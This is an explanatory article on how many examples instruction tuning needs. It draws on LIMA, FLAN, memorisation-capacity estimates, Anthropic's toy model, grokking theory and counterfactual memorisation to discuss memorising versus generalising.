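# Instruction tuning on small training sets: how many examples a language model needs, and how to count them

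## Instruction tuning and the puzzle of its small training sets

In instruction tuning, developers take a language model that can continue any text and train it on pairs of instructions and responses so that it learns to answer requests. It follows pre-training, a far larger stage in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text. Most chatbots in use today have gone through both, followed by further rounds of training.

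The number of pairs varies widely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) writes that around a million prompts are enough for a strong general model, and that small, focused sets can do well for plain chat without mathematics or code. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 pairs, and their model could follow kinds of instructions that were not in the set. This is surprising because a large network can store 1,000 pairs word for word, and would then fit its training data without any more general skill.

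### From continuing text to following instructions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Even a mid-sized model has several billion parameters. In pre-training, an algorithm runs through the training text, compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, and changes the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. The resulting model is called a base model.

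A base model continues a request as it would any other text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Fortune (2022) reported similar behaviour in GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, which might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests like it. Yet a base model often has the knowledge to answer. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with instruction tuning and further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

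OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes GPT-3's trouble following instructions to its training objective, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user asks. OpenAI's remedy combined example responses with reinforcement learning from human ratings, and used less than 2% as much compute and data as pre-training.

Training on example responses goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and instruction tuning is SFT on pairs of instructions and responses. One such pair might be the question about France and the response "The capital of France is Paris." Software joins the two with markers that show where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins. It then trains the model to reproduce the response token by token. With x for the instruction and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the response, the quantity that training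 reduces, the loss, is

L = −[log₂ p(y₁ | x) + log₂ p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log₂ p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Each term is the number of bits needed to encode one token, given everything before it. A token to which the model assigns a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a token with probability one in 1,024 takes 10 bits. This measure is called cross-entropy. Software usually averages it over tokens and uses natural logarithms, which give the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

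Pre-training uses the same loss, as Lambert points out, but applies it to every token. In instruction tuning, developers commonly mask the instruction, which excludes its tokens from the loss, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that, without masking, the model can memorise the prompts. The learning rate, which sets how far each update shifts the parameters, is also typically ten to a hundred times smaller in fine-tuning than in pre-training.

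An epoch is one full pass over the training set. The algorithm takes the examples in batches and updates the parameters after each batch. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 epochs over their 1,000 pairs in batches of 32, which comes to about 470 updates.

### Memorising and generalising

Memorisation means fitting the training examples in a way that does not help on new ones. Generalisation means doing well on cases that were not in the training set. In instruction tuning, these new cases are of three kinds.

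The easiest test of generalization is a new input for an instruction in the training set. For example, a model trained to translate a few hundred English sentences into French is given another English sentence. A new instruction of a trained type is harder. One of Zhou and colleagues' test prompts asked for a shakshuka recipe, and their training set contained related examples but not that request. The hardest test is a new type of task, or a language that no training pair uses. Zhou and colleagues' prompts of this kind included a request for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin. The boundary between a new instruction and a new type of task depends on how finely one sorts the tasks. Success on new inputs is weak evidence of success on new tasks.

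*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes an early experiment that tested instruction tuning on new types of task. The experiment used FLAN, one of the first instruction-tuned models, and 62 datasets with up to 30,000 examples from each. Training left out one whole type of task, such as translation, and the model was then tested on that type. Models of 68 and 137 billion parameters improved on it, but models of 8 billion or fewer got worse, so the same examples could help or harm depending on the model's size.

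The simplest sign of memorisation is a gap between a model's loss on its training examples and its loss on examples held out of training. If both losses fall together, the model is learning something that carries over to new cases. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, further training is mostly fitting the model to the particular examples in the training set.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this comparison in bits in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, on 2,000 sums with three-digit numbers. Accuracy on new sums rose from 77% to about 95%. They then measured how many more bits the adapter saved on the training answers than on an equal number of unseen answers. The difference was 215 bits in total, compared with 22 for control adapters trained on other sums. Subtracting the control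 leaves about 193 bits of memorisation, or about a tenth of a bit per example. The adapter has 2.2 million parameters and room for millions of bits.

Memorisation and generalisation can also occur in the same training run. In a second task, the adapter had to read a field from a personnel record in the prompt. Tan and colleagues also planted secret codes among the training examples. No prompt contained these codes, so the adapter could produce them only from memory. It answered every held-out question about the records correctly and stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes.

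For open-ended answers, held-out loss is a poorer guide. Zhou and colleagues tracked perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss, on 2,000 held-out examples. It rose during training, which normally means overfitting, but the model's answers improved. They therefore chose among saved versions of the model by hand. *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models on Human Demonstrations* reports the same divergence and finds that the model's probabilities grow more concentrated during training. A likely reason for the divergence is that a good answer can be worded in many ways, but held-out loss scores only one of them. A model that gives most of its probability to another wording has a high loss even if its answer is good. Any claim about how much data is enough therefore depends on whether the researchers measured loss or answer quality.

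### The room to memorise

The 1,000 pairs in the *LIMA* set contain roughly 750,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the original LLaMA models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so specifying one token without using context takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits. Memorising the whole set this way would take about 11 million bits.

This figure is too high, because text is predictable. Tan and colleagues trained a tiny model of 8 million parameters on Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Encoding a token from that vocabulary takes 11 bits without context, but the model needed only about 4 on held-out text. A large base model predicts ordinary prose much better, so it would probably have to store only a fraction of the 11 million bits to reproduce the 1,000 pairs.

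The other quantity to consider is the network's capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model holds about a particular dataset (unintended memorisation) from what it holds about the process that generated the data (generalisation). To measure memorisation alone, the team trained small GPT-style models from scratch on random tokens. A set of N sequences, each of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, carries N × S × log₂ V bits. Since the set has no pattern, any bits the trained model saves in encoding it must be bits the model has stored. As the set grows, the stored total rises and then levels off at the model's capacity.

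The measured capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter, with averages of 3.51 at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. *How much can language models memorize?*, the later conference version, gives the same figure. It is a lower bound, since a model trained with a better procedure might store more. The figure implies a capacity of about 25 billion bits for a model with 7 billion parameters, more than 2,000 times what the 1,000 pairs contain.

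Other set-ups give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), counted facts instead of random tokens and found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. An adapter can hold less in total because it has fewer parameters. Tan and colleagues estimate that an adapter of typical size for a 7-billion-parameter model, which has about 40 million parameters, could hold about 80 million bits.

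| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Room when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model | Multiple of 11 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | about 2,200 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 14 billion bits | about 1,200 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 5.5 billion bits | about 490 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapter only | 2 | 80 million bits | about 7 |

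A pre-trained model can still have room for new material. Tan and colleagues pre-trained a model of 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned all its weights on random sequences. It stored 3.95 bits per parameter, no less than a model trained from scratch, though it may have lost some of what it had learned before to make room.

Training time limits memorisation more than capacity does. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps to fill its capacity, while the *LIMA* run had fewer than 500. The planted secrets show roughly how much a short run can store. An eight-digit number carries 26.4 bits, of which the adapter stored an average of 4.5 after 3 exposures, 18.9 after 12, and 23.8 after 48. Zhou and colleagues kept a version of their model from between the fifth and tenth epochs, when it had seen each example five to ten times, which falls between the first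 two of these points. The comparison is loose because the models and learning rates differ, but it suggests that such a run can memorise a good part of its training set without memorising all of it.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on one explanation of the FLAN result. According to Hanada, the original paper suggested that smaller models used all their capacity on the training tasks and had none left for new ones. But a million pairs of 1,000 tokens each would take up 15 billion bits before compression, and an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 29 billion at 3.6 bits per parameter. If limited capacity was the problem at that size, the limit must have been on something other than storage.

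### Which size?

Classical learning theory gives little reason to expect good results from such small training sets. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes the classical view that a model able to memorise arbitrary data should not be expected to generalise. The theory's guarantees are useful only when the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of examples that a class of models can fit however they are labelled, is small compared with the training set. In instruction tuning, it is large by comparison. A model can still succeed without a guarantee, but the theory does not explain why a 1,000-pair set works. Zhou and colleagues propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that the model's abilities come almost entirely from pre-training and the pairs mainly select a format and style.

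Another explanation starts from the amount of data. Anthropic found that very small models stored individual data points when the dataset was small, and features shared across data points when it was large. If instruction tuning has a similar threshold, it should be possible to say how large a training set must be to cross it.

But the *LIMA* set has no single size. It holds 1,000 pairs and, by the averages that Zhou and colleagues give for each source, some 685,000 response tokens. More than half of those tokens come from 200 wikiHow articles, a fifth of the pairs. All 200 have "how to" questions as their prompts, and could count as 200 instructions or as one. Over 15 epochs the model went through 15,000 examples, of which 1,000 were different. If generalisation depends on data size, then, the question is which size, and researchers have proposed or used at least six:

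- The number of examples is the count that papers usually report, one for each pair of instruction and response.
- Counting tokens gives long responses more weight than short ones, in line with a loss that has one term per response token.
- The number of distinct instructions, or of distinct types of task, leaves out further examples of an instruction already in the set.
- A count of repeated passes multiplies unique examples by epochs and so measures the update budget, the total amount of training.
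- Effective data transferred is the amount of extra task data that a model trained from scratch would need to match a pre-trained one, and it credits the fine-tuning set with the data that pre-training stands in for.
- Measures in bits count information, either what a model absorbs in fine-tuning, as with the excess description length of *Bits That Count*, or the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on the task.

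## When networks memorise and when they generalise

Most of what researchers know about the switch from memorising to generalising comes from networks far smaller than any language model. With a small network, the experimenter can decide exactly what there is to learn and then look at what the network has stored. Anthropic found the threshold in January 2023 in one of the smallest of these networks. It compresses each input to two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane, and then tries to rebuild the input from them.

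### A network with two hidden dimensions

Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, called features. A feature is zero with probability S = 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about 10 active features. The features stand for properties that most texts lack, such as being in French or asking for a recipe. Anthropic scaled every input x to length 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W, which gives a hidden vector h = Wx with two dimensions, and rebuilds the input as

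x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′ over a fixed set of T inputs, using the whole set in each of 50,000 updates.

The network cannot represent all 10,000 features in two dimensions, and what it stores depends on the training set size, T. With a small training set, it stores the training inputs. Their hidden vectors are spread evenly around a circle, like the corners of a regular polygon, so each input has its own direction. The columns of W, one for each feature, are scattered irregularly. With a large training set, the columns for five features form a pentagon, and the network largely leaves out the other 9,995. Those five directions are also useful for new inputs, because new inputs contain the same features.

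To follow the change from one arrangement to the other, Anthropic measured how much of the hidden space each training input has to itself. The dimensionality of input i is

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all training inputs, including i. An input at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. An input that shares its hidden vector with nine others, and is at right angles to the rest, has a dimensionality of 1/10. On a regular polygon the value is 2/T for every corner, since T inputs divide two dimensions equally. A similar formula applies to features.

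In small training sets, the dimensionality of each input is close to 2/T and that of each feature is near zero. In large ones, the inputs fall to near zero and five features have clearly higher dimensionality than the rest. These five are still well below the 2/5 of a perfect pentagon, because the small contributions of the other 9,995 features add up. At sizes in between, inputs and features both have low dimensionality, and the loss on new inputs rises and then falls as data is added. This is a form of double descent, in which the loss on new cases falls, rises and falls again as the data or the model grows.

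The bump is small in Anthropic's runs. It reached a loss of about 1.01, while a network that output only zeros would have a loss of 1, since every input has length 1. The gain from generalising is even smaller, because five features carry on average 0.05% of an input's squared length. The toy model shows how a switch can happen, but not how much a real network would gain from it.

The size of the bump also depends on training. The bump grew with more epochs and with weaker weight decay (a steady pull of all the weights towards zero). A weight decay of 1.0, a hundred times the usual setting, removed the bump.

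Anthropic published replications by two outside researchers alongside the study. Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made each ten times as common, and found the same double descent. It also appeared with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers. Jermyn followed the original recipe and found the same stages at different sizes:

| | Anthropic | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Pure memorising ends at about | 700 inputs | 100 inputs |
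| Generalising features appear at about | 5,000 inputs | 20,000 inputs |
| Highest loss on new inputs | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither Jermyn nor Anthropic found the cause of the differences. Two teams followed the same recipe for a very simple network and got thresholds that differed by a factor of four or seven, so a single figure for a language model deserves little trust unless it comes with the full details of training.

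### How often a feature occurs

Jermyn also examined what determines the size at which generalising features appear. One possible factor was weight decay, which limits the length of the hidden vectors, so a polygon with more and more corners might eventually become too crowded to be useful. The other was repetition, since a network can separate a feature from others only after it has occurred several times alongside different features.

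When Jermyn varied the weight decay, the threshold did not move, though stronger weight decay should lower it if crowding were the cause. The threshold did move when he varied the rarity of the features. A feature occurs on average T(1 − S) times in the training set, and generalising features appeared once this number reached about 10, for very different values of S.

At S = 0.999, 10 occurrences take 10,000 inputs. Anthropic's threshold of 5,000 inputs corresponds to 5 occurrences and Jermyn's 20,000 to 20, so the figure of 10 is accurate to within about a factor of two. The curves for different rarities matched less closely in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn did not think repetition was the full explanation.

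The result suggests counting how often each thing to be learned occurs, rather than counting examples. As an illustration only, suppose that instruction tuning also needed 10 occurrences of each behaviour. Stopping after the answer, which happens in every example, would need 10 examples, while replying in verse, if it happened in 1 of 500, would need 5,000. A set of 1,000 pairs would then be enough to teach stopping but not verse. The real figure for a pre-trained model could be much lower, because the model may already have a feature for verse and need only a cue to use it. The threshold could also apply to something other than behaviours, and researchers have looked for one in the number of distinct instructions, using the string-rewriting experiments covered later.

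Jermyn's other extension concerns duplicates. Suppose that one input appears R times in the training set, that there are N features, and that an active feature has a typical size A. Learning a feature lowers the loss on each of the T(1 − S) inputs that contain it, a total benefit of about A × T(1 − S). Memorising the repeated input lowers the loss on its N(1 − S) active features, R times over, for a benefit of about R × A × N(1 − S). Memorising is worth more when

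R > T/N

up to a constant factor. The rarity of the features cancels out. In experiments with one repeated input, the boundary followed R = 0.4 T/N when T/N was large, but when T/N was small, the networks needed more copies than T/N before they memorised the input.

In one run with 30,000 inputs, T/N was 3 and a single input appeared five times. That input occupied one corner of the pentagon, leaving four features. When more than five inputs were repeated, five of them occupied all the corners and the network kept no general features. A network can thus memorise and generalise at once, but here the two compete for the same space. By this argument, copies of one example do more harm than extra epochs, because an extra pass over the set multiplies the benefits of memorising and generalising equally.

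### Grokking and the cost of memorising

The two-dimensional network can represent either inputs or features because it has no room for both. A language model has room to memorise a small fine-tuning set many times over, so lack of room cannot explain why it generalises. A different explanation comes from grokking, in which a network first fits its training set perfectly but fails on new cases, then gets the new cases right as well after much more training. The standard example is modular addition, in which the network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. It trains on some of the 12,769 possible questions and is tested on the rest.

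Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delayed success as a competition between two circuits, meaning two mechanisms inside the network that each turn questions into answers. One looks up stored answers and the other computes the sum. Both can fit the training set. With θ for the network's weights and α for the strength of weight decay, training reduces

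cross-entropy + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

The cross-entropy falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct answers, which usually takes larger weights, but the loss also includes a term that penalises large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

Grokking then needs a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one, and the generalising circuit must be more efficient and develop more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, the loss on new cases stayed high. When both circuits developed equally fast, the network generalised without a delay.

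The memorising circuit becomes less efficient with almost every example added to the training set, because it needs larger weights to store the new answer. The computing circuit already gives the right answer for the new example, so its efficiency stays the same. Memorising is therefore more efficient for very small sets and computing for large ones. The critical size is the one at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

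To test this, the team needed networks with only one of the circuits. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large sets and kept those in which more than 95% of the output came from the known trigonometric method for modular addition. At a given level of confidence, the memorising networks' weights grew with the size of the training set, while the generalising networks' weights did not.

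The theory also predicted a previously unreported effect, which Varma and colleagues named ungrokking. They took networks that had learned modular addition and continued training them on part of the same data. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on new cases fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The drop was sharp, and the subset size at which it occurred did not depend on the strength of weight decay, which matches what Jermyn found in the toy model. Instruction tuning is also continued training on a small set, so a long enough run could conceivably cause a similar loss of general skill. The *LIMA* run, at about 470 updates, was very short compared with grokking experiments.

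Results were mixed close to the critical training-set size. Of 200 runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with partial success on new cases, and one of these settled at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

The theory's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay, because grokking also occurs without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. They also expect the switch to be less clear-cut in realistic settings. The sharp switch in modular addition depends on there being no circuit between the slow, efficient one and the fast, inefficient one. Language modelling draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably vary widely in speed and efficiency.

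Efficiency determines where training ends up if it runs to completion. Most fine-tuning stops well before that, so speed matters too. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats the outcome as a race. It measures how many epochs small transformers need to memorise random answers, and how many they need to generalise on modular division with the same amount of information in the training set. Memorising time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

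epochs to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

A model needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise a dataset that would fill half its capacity, and about 37 to memorise one that would fill a tenth. Larger models therefore memorise faster. Beyond a certain size they memorise before they generalise, which produces grokking. Smaller models generalised immediately, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. On the largest datasets, no model size memorised first in every one of the ten runs.

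The modular division results show that a network with spare capacity can still generalise before it memorises if the general solution is quick to find, and pre-training could make it very quick to find. This weakens the argument that a model will memorise any dataset well below its capacity. Morris and colleagues trained models from scratch on random strings and on real text, and in both cases double descent began when the dataset outgrew the model's capacity in bits. By that standard, 1,000 pairs would be deep in the memorising range of a 7-billion-parameter model, because they would fill less than a two-thousandth of its capacity.

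Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Doubling the share of possible questions in the training set cut the time to generalise by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only 1.2. With weight decay of 1.0 or more, nearly every network generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria takes this to mean that weak weight decay can prevent generalisation however long training lasts, whereas Varma and colleagues' theory predicts only a delay. Kataria's runs stopped at 150,000 steps, so the results don't show whether the remaining networks would never have generalised or were just very slow.

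The size of the training set may even be the wrong thing to measure. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes transformers trained on single facts and on facts inferred by combining them. The speed of generalisation depended on the ratio of inferred facts to single ones. With the ratio fixed, a larger training set made no qualitative difference, and the paper suggests looking for a critical data distribution instead of a critical size. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) puts the approximate thresholds for GPT-2-style models at 3.6 inferred facts per single fact for slow generalisation and up to 18 for faster generalisation. As in Jermyn's experiments, generalisation depends on how often the training examples use what the model has to learn. Even the transformers that learned to combine facts never did so on cases outside the training distribution.

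### A critical data size for language models

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, brought the idea of a threshold to text. For a model M and a source of data 𝒟, they define the critical data size as

CDS(𝒟, M) = min { n : average test accuracy after training on n samples from 𝒟 ≥ ε }

where ε is the accuracy at which test performance levels off. The model must also reach nearly 100% accuracy on its training set. They expect three regimes. Well below the critical size, the model only memorises. Near it, the model memorises first and generalises later. Well above it, the model does both at about the same time.

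Modular addition fits this description. A one-layer transformer memorised its training set within about 500 steps, whatever the set's size. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, its accuracy on new questions stayed below 50%. At the critical size it reached 100% after about 3,500 steps, and with more examples the time fell to about 500 steps. The definition of critical data size does not include training time, but the result depends on it. Some of Varma and colleagues' runs generalised with 1,500 to 2,050 examples after millions of epochs, so a set that looks too small after a few thousand steps may be large enough in a much longer run.

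Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers to tell positive from negative reviews, using about 21,000 film reviews from IMDB and 352,000 business reviews from Yelp. Networks do not normally grok on such data, so the team multiplied the starting weights by 10 and used weak weight decay to slow generalisation. In one IMDB run, the model fitted its training reviews but stayed at chance on new ones for some 350,000 steps, then jumped to about 87% accuracy.

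That jump happened over training time, whereas the change with dataset size was gradual. Test accuracy on IMDB rose from about 67% to about 80% as the training set grew, and cutting the Yelp data to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger datasets and the messier structure of language smooth out the transition. A smooth transition is a problem for the definition of critical data size, because the size is then just a point on an ordinary learning curve, set by the choice of ε. A target of 70% accuracy gives one critical size and a target of 80% gives another, and neither marks a change in how the model works.

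The paper covers instruction tuning in a case study of one classification task from PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research. The task comes from Natural-Instructions, a large set of tasks with written instructions. Zhu and colleagues trained a one-layer encoder from scratch, with 6,500 examples for training and 650 for testing. As they added data, the model moved from slow to rapid generalisation. They take this as confirmation that instruction tuning also has a critical data size.

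The case study used a single task, so success on its test set shows only that the model can handle new inputs for a known instruction, which is the easiest kind of generalisation. The instruction is the same for every example, so the model can do the task without using it. But in the original FLAN experiments, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) found that the model did substantially worse on unseen types of task when it was trained on the inputs and answers without the instructions.

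The encoder also differs from a chatbot in that it picks a label and cannot write a response. It had no pre-training, so it had to learn the task and whatever English it needed from the 6,500 examples. Zhu and colleagues set its starting weights to ten times the usual size to make the delay visible. The experiment shows that a small text classifier trained from scratch generalises faster with more data. It does not estimate how many pairs a pre-trained model needs, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that clear transitions would be hard to observe in a model with 7 billion parameters.

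### Do larger models need more data?

Zhu and colleagues also found that the critical dataset size grows with model size. On IMDB, they varied the width of the hidden layer from 16 to 256 and the number of layers from two to six. Larger models needed a larger share of the reviews to reach the same accuracy. Under the usual scaling laws for language models, by contrast, a larger model reaches a given loss with less data.

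One possible reason is that larger models memorise more easily. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that, on modular addition with random answers, larger models memorised more of the training set. Another is that the set-up slows generalisation in larger networks. Zhu and colleagues' approximation is that the time to generalise grows with the logarithm of the initial weights' overall magnitude. A wider network has more weights, so multiplying them all by 10 may make it take longer to generalise than a narrower one. Kataria did not rescale the weights, and the wider networks generalised slightly sooner.

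In the FLAN experiments, by contrast, only the two largest of the five models improved on new types of task. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the capacity of the three smaller models, which had 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The length of the training run makes this explanation unlikely for most of the models. Tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. At 15 bits per token, memorising all of them without any help from context would take at most 3.7 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even the 2-billion-parameter model could hold about 7 billion bits. Only the smallest model, with room for 1.5 billion bits, could have run out of storage. Tuning may instead have damaged skills that the smaller models had been using on the held-out tasks, though the experiment did not test for this.

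Later models with fewer than 8 billion parameters could also follow instructions, so that size was not a general minimum. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters that follows instructions well and clearly beats a Qwen model of similar size on IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model followed each instruction. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version of that benchmark for Indian languages, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 65.1 on English prompts but averaged only 26.1 across 14 Indic languages. Larger models generally did better and had a smaller gap between languages.

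Capacity still affects what small models can learn. SmolLM2's developers removed function calling and other difficult examples from the fine-tuning data for the 360-million and 135-million-parameter versions to suit their capacity. They also pre-trained the 360-million-parameter version on 4 trillion tokens, more than the 2.49 trillion in the pre-training corpus for FLAN's 137-billion-parameter base model. Better pre-training, easier examples and further training on preferences may all have contributed to the improvement since 2021.

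These scores do not directly refute the FLAN result, because IFEval does not exclude task types that the models trained on. *TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025) comes closer to a direct test, with models of only 14 million parameters. It groups its 1,594 test questions by their similarity to the training examples, so it can measure success on familiar and unfamiliar requests separately.

Zhu and colleagues' result is compatible with the FLAN result. Zhu and colleagues trained models from scratch and tested them on new inputs for one task, whereas Wei and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models and tested them on new types of task. A larger model has more ways to memorise, but if it is pre-trained, it also has more general skills that fine-tuning can draw on. The experiments with models trained from scratch therefore cannot show that a larger chatbot needs a larger instruction set.

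### Which solution counts as memorising

In Anthropic's toy model, the inputs came from 10,000 independent features, but the network had only the training set to learn from. When the number of training examples, T, is far below 10,000, the inputs hardly overlap, and treating each one as a single feature fits the data as well as the true features do, while using only T features instead of 10,000. The data alone don't distinguish this memorisation from generalisation, because the same solution would generalise correctly if the inputs had really come from T features.

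Anthropic could check which solution generalised by drawing new inputs from the true process, and the solution with general features did better on them. For instruction data, nobody knows the true process. Suppose that a model trained on the 200 wikiHow articles in the *LIMA* set answers every "how to" question with a long article. This rule works for new wikiHow questions but may fail for a user who wants one sentence. Whether the model has generalised or memorised a quirk of the source depends on which new questions the tester chooses.

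For real text, Morris and colleagues use a larger model trained on much more data as a reference. They count information about an example as memorised only if the smaller model holds it and the reference does not. A different reference would give a different amount of memorisation.

Counterfactual memorisation avoids the need for a reference by asking what would have happened without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as

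mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the text before them. A common phrase has a low score, because a model can learn it from other documents. A list of unusual names has a high score if it appears only in this document.

Estimating the averages takes many models, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 for each of three collections of text. Each model was trained on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models saw any given document and about 300 did not. Among news articles, a report printed in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. Notices about stock options, which follow a template with only the company and the figures changed,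 scored about 0.04. The hardest texts also had low scores, since even models trained on them could not learn them well. Memorisation grew with the number of epochs, but after 60 epochs 85% of the news articles had never scored above 0.2.

The same experiment can measure how much one example influences another. Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy on a held-out document between models trained with and without a given training document. For most held-out documents, no single training document made a noticeable difference. When one did, it was often a near copy of the held-out document or a report of the same event. Highly memorised documents were not always influential, and those with memorisation scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence, perhaps because many of them were badly formatted text that didn't help the model predict other documents. Whether memorisation can accompany better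 results on other tasks is a separate question, which comes up again with repeated passes over the same examples.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough to make this method practical for a modest model. Training 400 models, each on a quarter of a 1,000-pair set, would take as much compute as 100 ordinary runs, and Zhang and colleagues found that rankings of examples were already fairly stable with 96 models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure that needs less compute, for cases where training so many models isn't feasible.

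Counterfactual memorisation underestimates how much a model has memorised text that has near-duplicates in the training set. If a set contains 100 copies of a text with one word changed in each, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, so every copy has a low score even though the model has memorised the text. Zhang and colleagues found that, among news articles with near-duplicates, scores fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

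The remedy is to remove the whole group at once, but the experimenter must then decide how large a group to remove. It could be a single wikiHow pair, all 200 wikiHow pairs, or every pair that asks for practical advice. Wei and colleagues removed very large groups by leaving out a whole type of task at a time. If a model loses accuracy on one pair when only that pair is missing, it had memorised the pair. If it loses the ability to translate when every translation pair is missing, it had learned translation from those pairs and could not learn it from the other tasks or from pre-training.

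## How many examples pre-trained models have needed

A pre-trained model begins fine-tuning with language and knowledge that the networks in the grokking experiments had to learn from their training sets. It can therefore learn from fewer examples, but the number depends on the behaviour and the test. Six examples visibly improved one behaviour of a chatbot, while accuracy on school mathematics was still rising at 7,500 examples.

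### General chat

Zhou and colleagues based their case for 1,000 pairs on a human preference study. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the pairs and had crowd workers compare its answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. The workers rated its answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings. The other systems' answers date from April 2023.

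The fifth comparison model was the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, and it also tended to lose. This comparison comes closest to testing data size because the base model is the same, but the two training sets also differ in quality and style. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 answers themselves. They rated 25 as excellent, 19 as acceptable, and 6 as failing to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts with no related training example, 9 answers were excellent and 4 failed.

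The team tested the effect of training set size alone by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on increasingly large samples of questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6, and the average grade stayed level even as the sample grew 16-fold. With the sample fixed at 2,000 examples, training on answers that had passed a quality filter gave an average grade half a point higher than training on unfiltered ones. Training on Stack Exchange data also gave a higher grade than training on 2,000 of the more uniform wikiHow articles, although the two sources differ in more than variety.

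In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters. For three of the base models, they compared training on random samples of 1,000 and 20,000 examples from the same datasets, using benchmarks for mathematics, coding, knowledge, exams and chat. Models trained on the larger samples were not consistently more accurate.

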